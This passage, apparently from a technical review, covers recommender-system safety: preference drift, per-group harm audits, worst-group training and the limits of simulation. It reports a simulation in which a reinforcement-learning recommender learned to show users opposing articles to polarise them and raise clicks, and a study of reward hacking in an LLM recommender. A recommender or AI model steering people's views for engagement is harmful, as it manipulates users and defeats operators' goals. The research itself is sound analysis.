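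The problem is non-convex, so this method can also stop at a policy that isn't the best. Chee and colleagues ran it from nine starting points for each user and kept the best result.

### What the gradient method gained

They tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens, with 100 films and 100 users in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if the IMDb Parent Guide rated it severe on any of the guide's five dimensions. The recommender showed one harmless film at a time, and the harm weight was 100. Each cell in the table gives the probability of a click and then the probability of harm, once users' tastes have settled.

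| Genre | Gradient method | Taking turns | Fixed tastes assumed | Random films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.810 / 0.055 | 0.774 / 0.070 | 0.778 / 0.071 | 0.487 / 0.162 |
| Adventure | 0.676 / 0.041 | 0.666 / 0.045 | 0.645 / 0.048 | 0.303 / 0.095 |
| Comedy | 0.717 / 0.045 | 0.684 / 0.054 | 0.645 / 0.062 | 0.306 / 0.116 |
| Fantasy | 0.649 / 0.034 | 0.662 / 0.034 | 0.603 / 0.040 | 0.223 / 0.082 |
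| Sci-fi | 0.812 / 0.037 | 0.742 / 0.055 | 0.749 / 0.054 | 0.385 / 0.129 |

For action films, the gradient method produced 23% less harm and 4% more clicks than the policy that assumes fixed tastes. That is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the 77% in the paper's introduction, which is the improvement in the objective for sci-fi compared with recommending films at random, something no platform does. In fantasy, taking turns got more clicks than the gradient method for the same harm, to three decimal places, although Chee and colleagues write that their method had more clicks and less harm than its competitors in every genre.

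The harm rates aren't estimates for any real platform. The researchers adjusted how readily users ignore recommendations in each genre so that harm would be common enough to study.

More surprisingly, raising the harm weight barely changed clicks or harm, and the gradient method had, if anything, less harm with a weight of zero. The improvement therefore seems to come almost entirely from accounting for drift rather than from the penalty. This makes some sense, because there is little conflict between the two goals in the model. Every click on a recommended film replaces a choice that might have been harmful, so keeping people on the platform protects them. The model cannot represent overuse, where the clicks themselves are the problem.

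The method's advantage also shrank as the researchers made harmful films more attractive relative to harmless ones, until the method did no better than taking turns. Platforms presumably most want to protect users who are strongly drawn to harmful material, but the extra mathematics may do very little for them.

Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite modelling work showing that fixed penalties can fail, or even increase harm in the long run, when users' tastes change. This is part of their case for RankAid, whose penalty grows with the user's vulnerability. But RankAid reacts only to the user's current state. Chee and colleagues add a prediction of how today's recommendations will change that state.

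### Systems that learn to change people

A system that can predict how recommendations change tastes can also exploit those changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on tastes.

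Their simulation has five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three news sources. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. Each session has 30 recommendations, and the recommender earns one point per click. The simulation lets recommendations change users in one way. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles tends to rise, up to a maximum of 75%. This rule is loosely based on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

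Suppose each opposing article raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. Showing the strongly left-wing user 30 left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would earn only 0.7 clicks, but would raise the chance of a click on each left-wing article from 40% to the maximum of 75%. The remaining 23 articles would then earn about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

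Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of a session to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the other side, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side. It used the same strategy for left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and for four users who had not been in the training. It mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist user, because nothing in this simulation could polarise that user.

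A much simpler policy got a similar number of clicks. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It also showed some opposing articles by chance, so it wasn't entirely free of polarisation. Training still produced the manipulative strategy every time the researchers repeated it. So a platform can't assume that a recommender will leave people's views alone just because there is little to gain from changing them.

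The simulation shows that if a recommender can get more clicks by shifting users' tastes, ordinary training can lead it to do so without anyone intending it. It doesn't show that any real recommender does this. Planning only one step ahead would remove the incentive to shift tastes, because the recommender would never give up a click now for more clicks later, but it could still shift them by accident.

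### Penalising changes in taste

Engineers could instead penalise the shift itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) add two terms to the engagement objective. The first measures how much the user would have valued the chosen items with their initial tastes. The second measures the same thing with the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations. They call these changes in taste natural preference shifts.

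Suppose item A scores 0.9 by a user's current tastes, 0.1 by their initial tastes and 0.2 by their natural ones, while item B scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. A gets more engagement, but B has the higher total, 1.7 against 1.2. A recommender that has made someone love A therefore scores better by recommending B.

Nobody can observe a user's tastes directly, let alone the tastes they would have had under another system. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network on past recommendations and choices to estimate the user's tastes at each step. They have to assume a formula that predicts the next choice from those tastes. They can then run the network forward to predict how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

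The test used simulated users, whose tastes shifted towards those they expected the system to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also behaved more predictably, which gave the recommender an incentive to push users towards those tastes. The table compares recommenders that plan one step ahead with those that plan for the long term.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value to initial tastes | Value to natural tastes | Sum |
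|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but the items it got people to choose had negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty made that value positive. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slightly lower. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so its increase isn't independent evidence that users were better off.

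A penalised long-term recommender trained entirely on the neural network's imitation users still had a sum of 15.52 with the "real" simulated users, close to the 16.05 in the table. The network was less reliable for auditing. It correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it greatly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one, putting its value to natural tastes at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09.

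*Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns the same idea into a limit. It compares the user's preferences with those they would have under a baseline policy, then caps how far they may shift in one step, to prevent sudden changes, and in total, to prevent small changes from adding up. Someone still has to choose the baseline. Random recommendations are not necessarily neutral, because if half the catalogue is violent, about half of a random feed will be too.

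A larger difficulty is that a change in taste can be good for someone. A person with an eating disorder may already want dieting videos when they join a platform. A penalty for shifting users away from their initial tastes would discourage the recommender from leading that person towards anything else. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a milder version of the problem, in which someone becomes interested in politics for their own reasons and a system tied to their earlier interests would serve them poorly.

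These two lines of research conflict. Chee and colleagues' gradient method lowers harm partly by steering users' tastes away from harmful films without asking them. Carroll and colleagues' measure could flag that as a suspicious shift, even though the steering is meant to protect users. Neither method can establish whether the steering is legitimate, because that depends on whether the user would endorse it. A platform could find out by asking, at least with adults who are well enough to judge. Steering someone away from material they have said they want to avoid is much easier to defend than steering them away from a political view.

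### Adding a goal of ending the session

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) addresses overuse, which the model of Chee and colleagues leaves out. Its recommender has two modules. PutIn gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. PutOut gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. Each module keeps a running estimate, weighted toward recent results, of how well each kind of content serves its goal.

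The simulated users have two ways of deciding, much like the two selves of Kleinberg and colleagues. A habit system values actions by how rewarding they have been, and a planning system works out where they lead. The user acts on a mixture,

$$Q = m\,Q_{\text{plan}} + (1-m)\,Q_{\text{habit}},$$

where $m$ is the weight on planning. Suppose planning values scrolling at −2 and a walk at 3, while habit values them at 5 and 1. With $m = 0.7$, scrolling is worth 0.1 and the walk 2.4, so the user goes for a walk. With $m = 0.3$, scrolling is worth 2.9 and the walk 1.6, so the user keeps scrolling. In the simulation, short sessions can turn into long ones, and long ones have bad after-effects.

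Livella and colleagues simulated three populations. Most content is addictive for the first (ADD) and non-addictive for the second (NOSM), while the third (NTRL) has some of each. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for every combination of settings and classified each 200-step stretch as healthy, addicted, balanced or uncertain. Balanced users alternate between social media and healthy activities.

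With a comparison system made of two engagement-seeking modules, most of the ADD population became addicted, the NOSM population gradually left the platform, and balanced use was rare. Replacing one of these modules with PutOut reduced addiction, but many users eventually stopped using the platform. Slowing PutIn's learning helped, because PutOut could then adapt in time to discourage long sessions. The paired version, in which every interaction updates both modules, worked best. It made balanced use more stable, substantially reduced addiction in all three populations, and still worked with 16 kinds of content instead of four.

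According to the paper's abstract, this didn't sacrifice engagement. But the three-page paper gives no numbers for addiction or engagement, so readers can't tell how much addiction fell or how engagement changed. The paper also reports that addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

A platform might not need a second goal if overuse eventually drives people away. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model users whose interest runs down as they consume and recovers when they rest. A system that wants people to keep coming back should then answer some visits with a suggestion to take a break. The best share of visits for this is

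$$\max\!\left(1 - \frac{2a}{b},\; 0\right),$$

where $a$ is how fast a user's visits decline without good recommendations, and $b$ is how strongly good recommendations bring the user back. If $b$ is four times $a$, the system should suggest a break on half of all visits. If $b$ is at most twice $a$, it should never suggest one.

In the first case, the model predicts a third more visits than with no breaks. But half of those visits end in a suggested break, so the user consumes a third less content. That may well be good for the user, but a platform that earns money from each video would have reason to refuse. In a simulation based on MovieLens ratings, Saig and Rosenfeld's learned breaks raised long-term engagement by 6.0%. A simple rule that forced a break above a certain rate of use raised it by 5.7%, although the researchers had picked the threshold in hindsight. So a platform that can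 find the right threshold can get most of the benefit without personalising breaks.

### What simulation can and cannot settle

These experiments have to use simulated users, because a log contains only people's responses to the recommendations they received. In a simulation, researchers can run two policies on the same user, observe that user's tastes directly, and train a recommender that might be dangerous without exposing real people to it. They can also disprove the general claim that taking turns is always safe by finding one counterexample, whether or not any real user behaves that way.

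But a simulation can't establish how real people's tastes change, and the models here use conflicting rules for it. In Chee and colleagues' model, a left-wing user who reads a right-wing article moves to the right, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, merely seeing the article makes the same user more committed to the left. A recommender trained to reduce polarisation under one rule could increase it under the other.

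Both models also leave out users who resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to stop their tastes from drifting. If many people do this, models with passive users will overstate the drift. Preferences inferred from the log with these models would also be wrong, because a user who ignores a video out of self-control looks the same in the log as one who finds it boring.

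Fitting a model to real data helps, as in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026). It estimates how strongly past viewing increases the appeal of watching more, and uses the fitted model to train a simulator for testing ways to reduce addiction. But a model can fit the data well and still explain it wrongly. Someone who watches more cooking videos every month may be growing fonder of cooking, or the recommender may be getting better at finding videos that suit an unchanged taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, describes how a temporary change to a feed can have lasting effects because the system has learned from users' responses.

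Simulation is useful for rejecting recommender designs before launch. A team can test each design under several rules for how users' tastes change, including rules that contradict each other, and drop any design that does serious damage under a plausible rule. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, since real users' tastes may change in a way that none of the rules covered.

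## Checking whether every goal is met for every user group

Suppose a platform allows at most 1.5% of its recommendations to be harmful. Adults make up 90% of its users and minors the other 10%, and the harmful share is 0.5% for adults and 6% for minors. The average is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.05%, so the platform meets its limit overall even though the rate for minors is four times the limit.

An operator can find such cases only by checking each goal separately for each group. The test of the paired recommender included this check for three simulated populations, but many of the other studies described so far report only averages.

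### An audit table

In an invented audit of that platform, the auditors took one list of ten items from each of 4,000 users and labelled one random item from each list. They also measured quality as NDCG@10, with a minimum of 0.35. Forty users had told the platform that they were sensitive to content about self-harm, and the audit also counts each of them as an adult or a minor.

| Goal | Group | Users | Estimate | 95% interval | Verdict |
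|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at most 1.5% | Everyone | 4,000 | 1.05% | 0.8% to 1.4% | Met |
| | Adults | 3,600 | 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.8% | Met |
| | Minors | 400 | 6.0% | 4.1% to 8.8% | Not met |
| | Sensitive to self-harm | 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% | Unclear |
| Quality at least 0.35 | Everyone | 4,000 | 0.405 | 0.396 to 0.414 | Met |
| | Adults | 3,600 | 0.41 | 0.40 to 0.42 | Met |
| | Minors | 400 | 0.36 | 0.33 to 0.39 | Unclear |
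| | Sensitive to self-harm | 40 | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.39 | Unclear |

A goal counts as met only if the whole interval is on the right side of the limit, and as not met only if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise the verdict is "unclear", and the team needs more data. The row with an estimate of 0% is the most likely to mislead. It looks like the best result in the table, but finding no harm in 40 recommendations is compatible with a harm rate almost six times the limit.

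Collecting more data narrows the interval slowly. The estimate of quality for minors is only 0.01 above the minimum, and its interval extends 0.03 either side. Narrowing that to 0.01 either side would take nine times as many minors, or 3,600 instead of 400.

The intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in the labels, which can differ between groups. If the labels catch 90% of harmful videos in one language but only 50% in another, a measured rate of 0.9% means a true rate of 1% for viewers in the first language and 1.8% for viewers in the second. Both groups would appear to be within the 1.5% limit. Auditors should therefore have people check a sample of the labels in every group.

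### How little testing rare groups get

SafeRec's film conversations are a good example of how quickly the data runs out. Hao and colleagues report how often each of the 20 sensitivities occurs in the dataset, and they used 1,212 conversations for testing. If the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, it contains roughly these numbers:

| Sensitivity | Share of cases | Expected test conversations | Top of the 95% interval if none fail |
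|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 43.64% | 529 | 0.7% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.82% | 10 | 31% |
| Needles and medical procedures | 0.01% | Probably none | 100% |

The last column gives the highest failure rate that would still be plausible after a perfect test result. If 30% of the self-harm conversations led to an unsafe list, a test of ten conversations would still produce only safe lists about 3% of the time. The ten lists contain 100 films, but they count as ten tests rather than 100, because a model that misunderstands what one person wants to avoid will probably recommend several unsafe films to that person.

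These groups are also too small to affect the average much. The ten rarest sensitivities together make up less than 5% of the cases. On films, 1.22% of the top five recommendations from the Llama-3.1-8B version of SafeCRS broke the user's constraint. Even if every film it recommended to people with the self-harm sensitivity had been unsafe, that would have added only about 0.82 percentage points to that rate. Nothing suggests this happened, but the average can't rule it out.

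Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 conversations with no failures. A random test set would need about 36,000 conversations to include that many self-harm cases, but SafeRec has only 21,425 film conversations in total. The sensible alternative is to collect extra test cases for the rare groups, then weight each group by its real share when calculating the overall average. This would take fairly little work for SafeRec, because its constraints are template sentences that software can add to other suitable requests.

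Checking many groups also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. A check at 95% confidence has a 5% chance of passing a group whose true rate is exactly at the limit, so with 20 such groups, one would pass on average. Auditors can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the 20 groups, but each group then needs 597 clean conversations instead of 299.

### A separate limit for each group

The most direct remedy is to write the groups into the training problem:

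$$\max_\theta \; Q(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_g(\theta) \le b_g \;\text{ for every group } g,$$

where $H_g$ is the measured harm for group $g$ and $b_g$ is that group's limit. Each limit gets its own multiplier, which rises while that group is over its limit.

On the invented platform, a single overall limit of 1.5% would have no effect, because average harm is 1.05% and the multiplier would stay at zero. With separate limits and a step size of 50, the multiplier for minors rises by 50 × (0.06 − 0.015) = 2.25 in the first update, while the multiplier for adults stays at zero. Training then penalizes harm in the recommendations that minors receive and leaves the rest mostly unchanged, provided that the model has some information about who is a minor.

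Small groups make the updates noisy. A batch of 1,000 recommendations includes about 100 to minors. If the true harm rate for minors is 1.5%, the measured rate will typically fall between 0.3% and 2.7%. To reduce the noise, the team can average over several batches or include more minors in each one.

Operators can also use conformal risk control to set a separate filter threshold for each group. With a 1.5% limit, each group needs at least 66 users in the held-out data, even if none of them see anything unwanted.

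### Training for the worst-served group

Someone has to choose the limits, and for recommendation quality there may be no obvious minimum. An alternative is to make the largest group loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss for group $g$. This differs from making the groups equal, which a team could achieve by giving everyone equally bad recommendations.

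One reason to check each group separately is that training on the average loss can make a disparity between groups grow, as Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) showed. A minority group contributes little to the average, so the model performs badly for it, some of its members leave, and it contributes even less in the next round of training.

The same process can make the results of a harm audit look better. Suppose 20% of the minors on the invented platform leave every month, compared with 5% of the adults. After six months, minors make up 3.8% of users instead of 10%, and average harm has fallen from 1.05% to 0.71%, although nobody's feed has improved.

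Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, a study from Amazon and two universities, compared several ways of training for badly served users. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives each group a weight $\omega_g$ and trains on the weighted sum of the group losses. Before each step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses:

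$$\omega_g \leftarrow \frac{\omega_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{k} \omega_{k}\, e^{\eta L_{k}}}.$$

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, a step size of $\eta = 1$ changes the weights to 0.40 and 0.60 after one step, and to 0.31 and 0.69 after a second if the losses stay the same. Streaming DRO updates the weights the same way but uses a smoothed estimate of each group's loss, which reduces the noise from small batches.

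Their third method, CVaR, trains on the users with the highest losses in each batch, without dividing them into groups. If the team sets the fraction at 30%, the method trains on the 30 users with the highest losses in a batch of 100.

The main test used browsing data from 22,178 customers of an online shop. Acharya and colleagues grouped them in two overlapping ways, by how popular the items they viewed were and by how long their history was. Group and streaming DRO can use only one grouping at a time. The table gives NDCG@20 for some of the groups.

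| Training method | Niche tastes | Short history | Long history | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.212 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.223 |
| Group DRO, by popularity | 0.216 | 0.194 | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| Group DRO, by history length | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.236 |
| Streaming DRO, by history length | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.280 | 0.237 |
| CVaR | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.279 | 0.241 |

People with short histories had the worst recommendations under standard training, and CVaR improved theirs by 11%. People with niche tastes did better when the groups protected in training were defined by history length than when they were defined by popularity, even though one of the popularity groups consisted of exactly these people.

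The improvement in every group, as well as in the average, is a little suspicious. If standard training had already found the best possible average, concentrating on badly served users should have lowered it. Perhaps the standard model still had room to improve, and hard examples are more useful to learn from. Acharya and colleagues also tuned the settings specific to the DRO methods, which gave those methods several attempts, and picked the settings with the best overall NDCG. A team that wants to protect a particular group should pick the settings that work best for that group.

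Protecting a tiny group can make recommendations worse for everyone else. In one version of the test, only 20 customers counted as having a long history. The standard model's NDCG for them was 0.013, which a single correct prediction at about rank 13 would produce. Acharya and colleagues weighted each group by the inverse of its size, so that each of the 20 counted about 1,100 times. The group's NDCG rose to 0.155, but NDCG fell by 5.5% for customers with short histories and by 3.5% for those with medium ones, who together made up nearly all the customers. With only 20 people in the group, even this large improvement wasn't statistically significant. Group DRO, which is supposed to help the worst-off group, left these 20 customers with an NDCG of zero.

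*Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* explains, for groups of items, that worst-group training can also miss the best solution when batches are small. Suppose two groups both have a true loss of 0.5, but in each batch, by chance, one has a loss of 0.3 and the other 0.7. The worst loss in every batch is then 0.7, although neither group is really worse off, so training keeps correcting for random differences between the groups.

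### Protecting the worst-served users

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average outcome among the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of cases. In *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023) apply it to a model that recommends items from the behaviour of similar users. For $n$ users with losses $\ell_u$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\xi \Big\{ \xi + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{u=1}^{n} \max(0,\; \ell_u - \xi) \Big\}.$$

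The number $\xi$ acts as a cut-off between the worst-served users and the rest. Suppose eight of ten users have a loss of 0.1, one has 0.5 and one has 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst-off fraction is two users, whose average loss is 0.7. At $\xi = 0.5$, only the last user is above the cut-off, so the formula also gives 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7. The formula lets training adjust $\xi$ and the model together without first sorting the users.

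The sharp corner in $\max(0, \cdot)$ is a problem in large systems because it ties the items together, while the usual fast method updates each item separately. Togashi and colleagues smooth the corner, which gives each user a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is close to 1 if the user's loss is well above the cut-off and close to 0 if it is well below. Training updates the cut-off, the weights and the model in turn, and each round takes little more computation than the usual method. They report strong results for the worst-served users.

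"Safe" in their title refers to the risk that dissatisfied users will leave. Nearly all work on worst-group and CVaR training likewise protects recommendation quality. Singh and colleagues are a partial exception. According to Acharya and colleagues, Singh's team applied CVaR in safe reinforcement learning, where it improves the worst sequences of rewards. If the reward includes a penalty for harm, the same approach would protect the users whose sessions go worst.

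Replacing the preference loss with harm is simple in theory. On the invented platform, the CVaR of harm at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 6%, the rate for minors. Calculating it doesn't require knowing anyone's age, but it does require a good estimate of each user's harm rate. Suppose every user has the same 1% chance of seeing something harmful at each position. In a single list of ten, about 9.6% of users will see a harmful item by chance, and the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 10%, although all users face the same risk. With 1,000 recommendations per user, the CVaR falls to about 1.6%. Training on CVaR with short lists would therefore mostly respond to chance differences between users.

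CVaR can also apply to groups. *Equity by Design?* (2026) measures how far each group's recommendations fall short of the best lists its members could have had, then minimises the average shortfall among a chosen fraction of the groups, those that are worst off. With ten groups and a fraction of 0.2, training concentrates on the two worst-off groups. All groups count equally, whatever their size, so this works best when each group is large enough to measure its shortfall reliably.

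### Losses that the average conceals

A team that checks its system by age and sex may still miss the group that a change affects most. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, found a large example of this when they trained a small language model to recommend products. They first trained the model to imitate customers' purchases, then used reinforcement learning, with scores from an older recommender trained on customers' behaviour as the reward.

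The experiments used two Amazon datasets, Beauty and Sports, and encoded each product either as a sequence of tokens that describe it ("semantic") or as a single token ("atomic"). The hit rate is the share of users whose next product appeared in the top ten recommendations. The table gives its change relative to the model before reinforcement learning.

| Setting | Everyone | Users whose next product had middling popularity | The same users, with a corrected reward |
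|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, semantic | −1% | −9% | +16% |
| Beauty, atomic | −1% | −28% | −2% |
| Sports, atomic | +2% | −47% | −21% |
| Sports, semantic | −12% | −56% | +21% |

In three of the four settings, the overall change was too small to be statistically significant. The users in the third column made up 42% of the Beauty users and 38% of the Sports users, but their losses barely changed the average because the model already rarely predicted their choices correctly. In the first row, a 9% fall amounts to about 20 hits out of roughly 1,340.

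The cause was a part of the reward that didn't depend on the user. Suppose product A scores 8 on average across all users and 8.5 for a particular user, while product B scores 3 on average and 6 for that user. The raw reward is higher for A, which everyone is fairly likely to want. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.5 for A and 3 for B, so the reward is now higher for B, which suits this user unusually well. The corrected reward in the table also divides by how much each product's score varies between users.

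In the first setting, the correction lowered the hit rate for users whose next product was popular from 15.6% with the raw reward to 14.2% with the corrected one.

The study measured accuracy, not harm, and its groups depend on what a person buys next, so the same customer could be in a different group a week later. But a harm reward could fail in the same way. If a safety score mostly reflects how risky an item is for people in general, training will steer everyone towards items with good average scores, and someone with an unusual phobia will gain little.

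### Harm to individuals within a group

A change can make some people worse off without this showing in their group's average. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four patients who can each have surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery for everyone at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the eight decisions it leaves the patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and cuts the share of decisions that harm the patient from a half to a quarter.

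The harm rate is the probability that someone does worse under the new option than they would have under the old one. The training method subtracts a multiple of this rate from the outcome, so a small average gain no longer justifies harming many people.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same moment. If both outcomes follow a normal distribution, the harm rate is

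$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{old}}\,\sigma_{\text{new}}}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation under each option, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two outcomes. An experiment can estimate everything here except $\rho$.

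The share of users a new feed makes worse off can depend heavily on $\rho$, the correlation between a person's outcomes under the old and new feeds. Suppose the new feed raises average well-being by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 5 points under either feed. If the two outcomes are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), the new feed makes 44% of users worse off. At $\rho = 0.9$ the figure is 33%, and at $\rho = 0.99$ it is 8%. Li, Wu and Shi recommend repeating the calculation over a plausible range of $\rho$. A platform can also narrow the range by giving the same people both feeds in different weeks, although the first feed may affect how they respond to the second.

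### Missing labels and overlapping groups

These checks require the operator to know which group each user belongs to, and often it doesn't. Acharya and colleagues point out that people may not disclose their age or ethnicity and that data protection law restricts the use of such attributes. Collecting a list of users with eating disorders to protect them would itself create a serious risk.

Training can partly avoid the need for group labels. CVaR doesn't use them, and *Fair Sequential Recommendation without User Demographics* describes a method that uses the model's gradients to estimate which users it serves badly. But an audit does need them, because a team can't show that minors are within the limit without knowing who is a minor. The least intrusive solution is probably a panel of volunteers who agree to share the relevant facts for testing only. Volunteers may differ from other users,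 so this is weaker evidence than a random sample, but it's much better than leaving the row blank.

People also belong to several groups at once, and checking one category at a time can miss harm where groups overlap. Here is an invented platform with four equally large sets of users:

| | Urban | Rural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Adults | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Average | 2% | 2% | 2% |

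With a limit of 2.5%, minors, adults, urban users and rural users all pass, although half of all users see 4% harmful items.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten yes/no categories produce up to 1,024 combinations, most of which will contain very few people. Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, study the same problem in training. They first prove that ignoring groups can cause a permanent loss. Suppose two-thirds of users want only item X and the rest want only item Y. A system that can't tell them apart does best by always showing X, which disappoints a third of users however much data it collects.

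They then compare two remedies. A system can learn separately for every combination of categories, which is eventually accurate but slow for rare combinations. Or it can learn once per category and, for each user, borrow estimates from the categories that user belongs to. This takes 11 sets of estimates (one for each of the ten categories and one for everybody) instead of 1,024. In simulations with book and board game ratings, borrowing could work better when people in a combination had tastes close to those of the wider categories, while separate learning worked better when their tastes differed.

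For harm, borrowing data from broader groups is risky in the cases that matter most. A teenager recovering from an eating disorder may be much more vulnerable than either teenagers or people with eating disorders in general. It makes sense for auditors to choose a few combinations of traits in advance, based on clinical or legal concern, and collect enough data on those. They can then search the remaining combinations for unusually high rates of harm and confirm anything they find on fresh data.

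### When the limits cannot all be met

Adding groups and goals adds limits, and at some point no system may satisfy them all. Gu and colleagues write the set of acceptable policies as

$$\Pi_C = \bigcap_{i=1}^{m} \{\pi : C_i(\pi) \le b_i\},$$

which means the policies that keep every cost $C_i$ within its limit $b_i$. A minimum for quality fits the same form if the team treats lost quality as a cost. Each new limit can only shrink this set, and the set can be empty even though every limit looks reasonable alone.

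The limits may also protect different parties. *Equity by Design?* studies a marketplace that guarantees sellers a minimum benefit. As the guarantee became stricter, buyers' average benefit fell with lists of five or ten items but stayed nearly flat with a single recommendation. A team that promises a minimum to both sides may be able to keep both promises on one page of its site but not on another.

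Suppose the invented platform wants harm for minors to be at most 1% and quality for minors to be at least 0.35. With its best models for minors, 1% harm allows a quality of 0.31, and each additional percentage point of harm adds 0.04, so a quality of 0.35 requires 2% harm. Ordinary training would raise the multipliers on both limits without end. This is a sign that the platform can't meet both goals, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are.

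A better test is to set aside the goal of maximising quality for a moment and look for the smallest relaxation $s$ that makes all the limits achievable:

$$\min_{\theta,\,s} \; s \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\theta) \le (1+s)\,b_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad s \ge 0.$$

For a minimum, the limit becomes $(1-s)$ times the original. If the solution is $s = 0$, the limits are compatible. Here $s$ is about 0.10, which corresponds to 1.1% harm and a quality of 0.314. The team can then drop one limit at a time and repeat the test. If dropping a limit brings $s$ to zero, that limit is part of the conflict.

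A positive answer shows only that training found no suitable model, since a different model might do better. Sometimes a team can also prove that no model can meet the limits. Suppose that 70% of the products minors chose in the test data carry a harm label. Then a recommender that shows only harmless items can have a recall of at most 0.30 on that data, so it cannot meet a minimum of 0.35. Before any training, it is worth checking whether a perfect recommender, which knows all the labels and all the right answers, could meet the limits, because this takes little effort. If even the perfect recommender fails, the team has to change the catalogue, the measurements or the limits.

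The relaxation test treats a 10% excess of harm and a 10% shortfall in quality as equally bad, which few people would accept when the users are children. A team that puts safety first would keep the harm limit at 1% and report a quality of 0.31 against a target of 0.35. The team's report should list the conflicting limits, the closest result for each affected group, which limit the team relaxed, and who approved that choice, because saying only that the system "balances" the goals would hide these details.

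It also helps to decide beforehand what happens if no model passes. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a learning algorithm that does not always return a new policy. In a test on diabetes treatment, the algorithm had to avoid increasing episodes of low blood sugar. A standard algorithm always produced a new treatment policy and often made these episodes more common. The paper's algorithm sometimes returned no policy, but it never returned one that made the episodes more common. It took longer to recommend a change because it needed more data.

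For a recommender, declining to change means keeping the current model, which is reasonable only if that model is within the limits. In the first example, 6% of the items the current model shows minors are harmful, so keeping it would be the worst option. A strict filter for minors or a feed chosen by editors would be a better fallback, and the team should audit it for each group in advance.

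## Testing on real users whether less harm costs engagement

An audit can measure how much harm reaches each group of users, but not how people respond when there is less of it. They might use the service as before, use it less, or look for the harmful material elsewhere. Measuring their response requires a live test, in which randomly selected users get the new system while others keep the old one.

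### Why old logs can't settle the question

A log records how people reacted to the items they saw, and a safer recommender will show them different items. Analysts can partly correct for this by reweighting the log:

$$\hat V_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i)}\, r_i.$$

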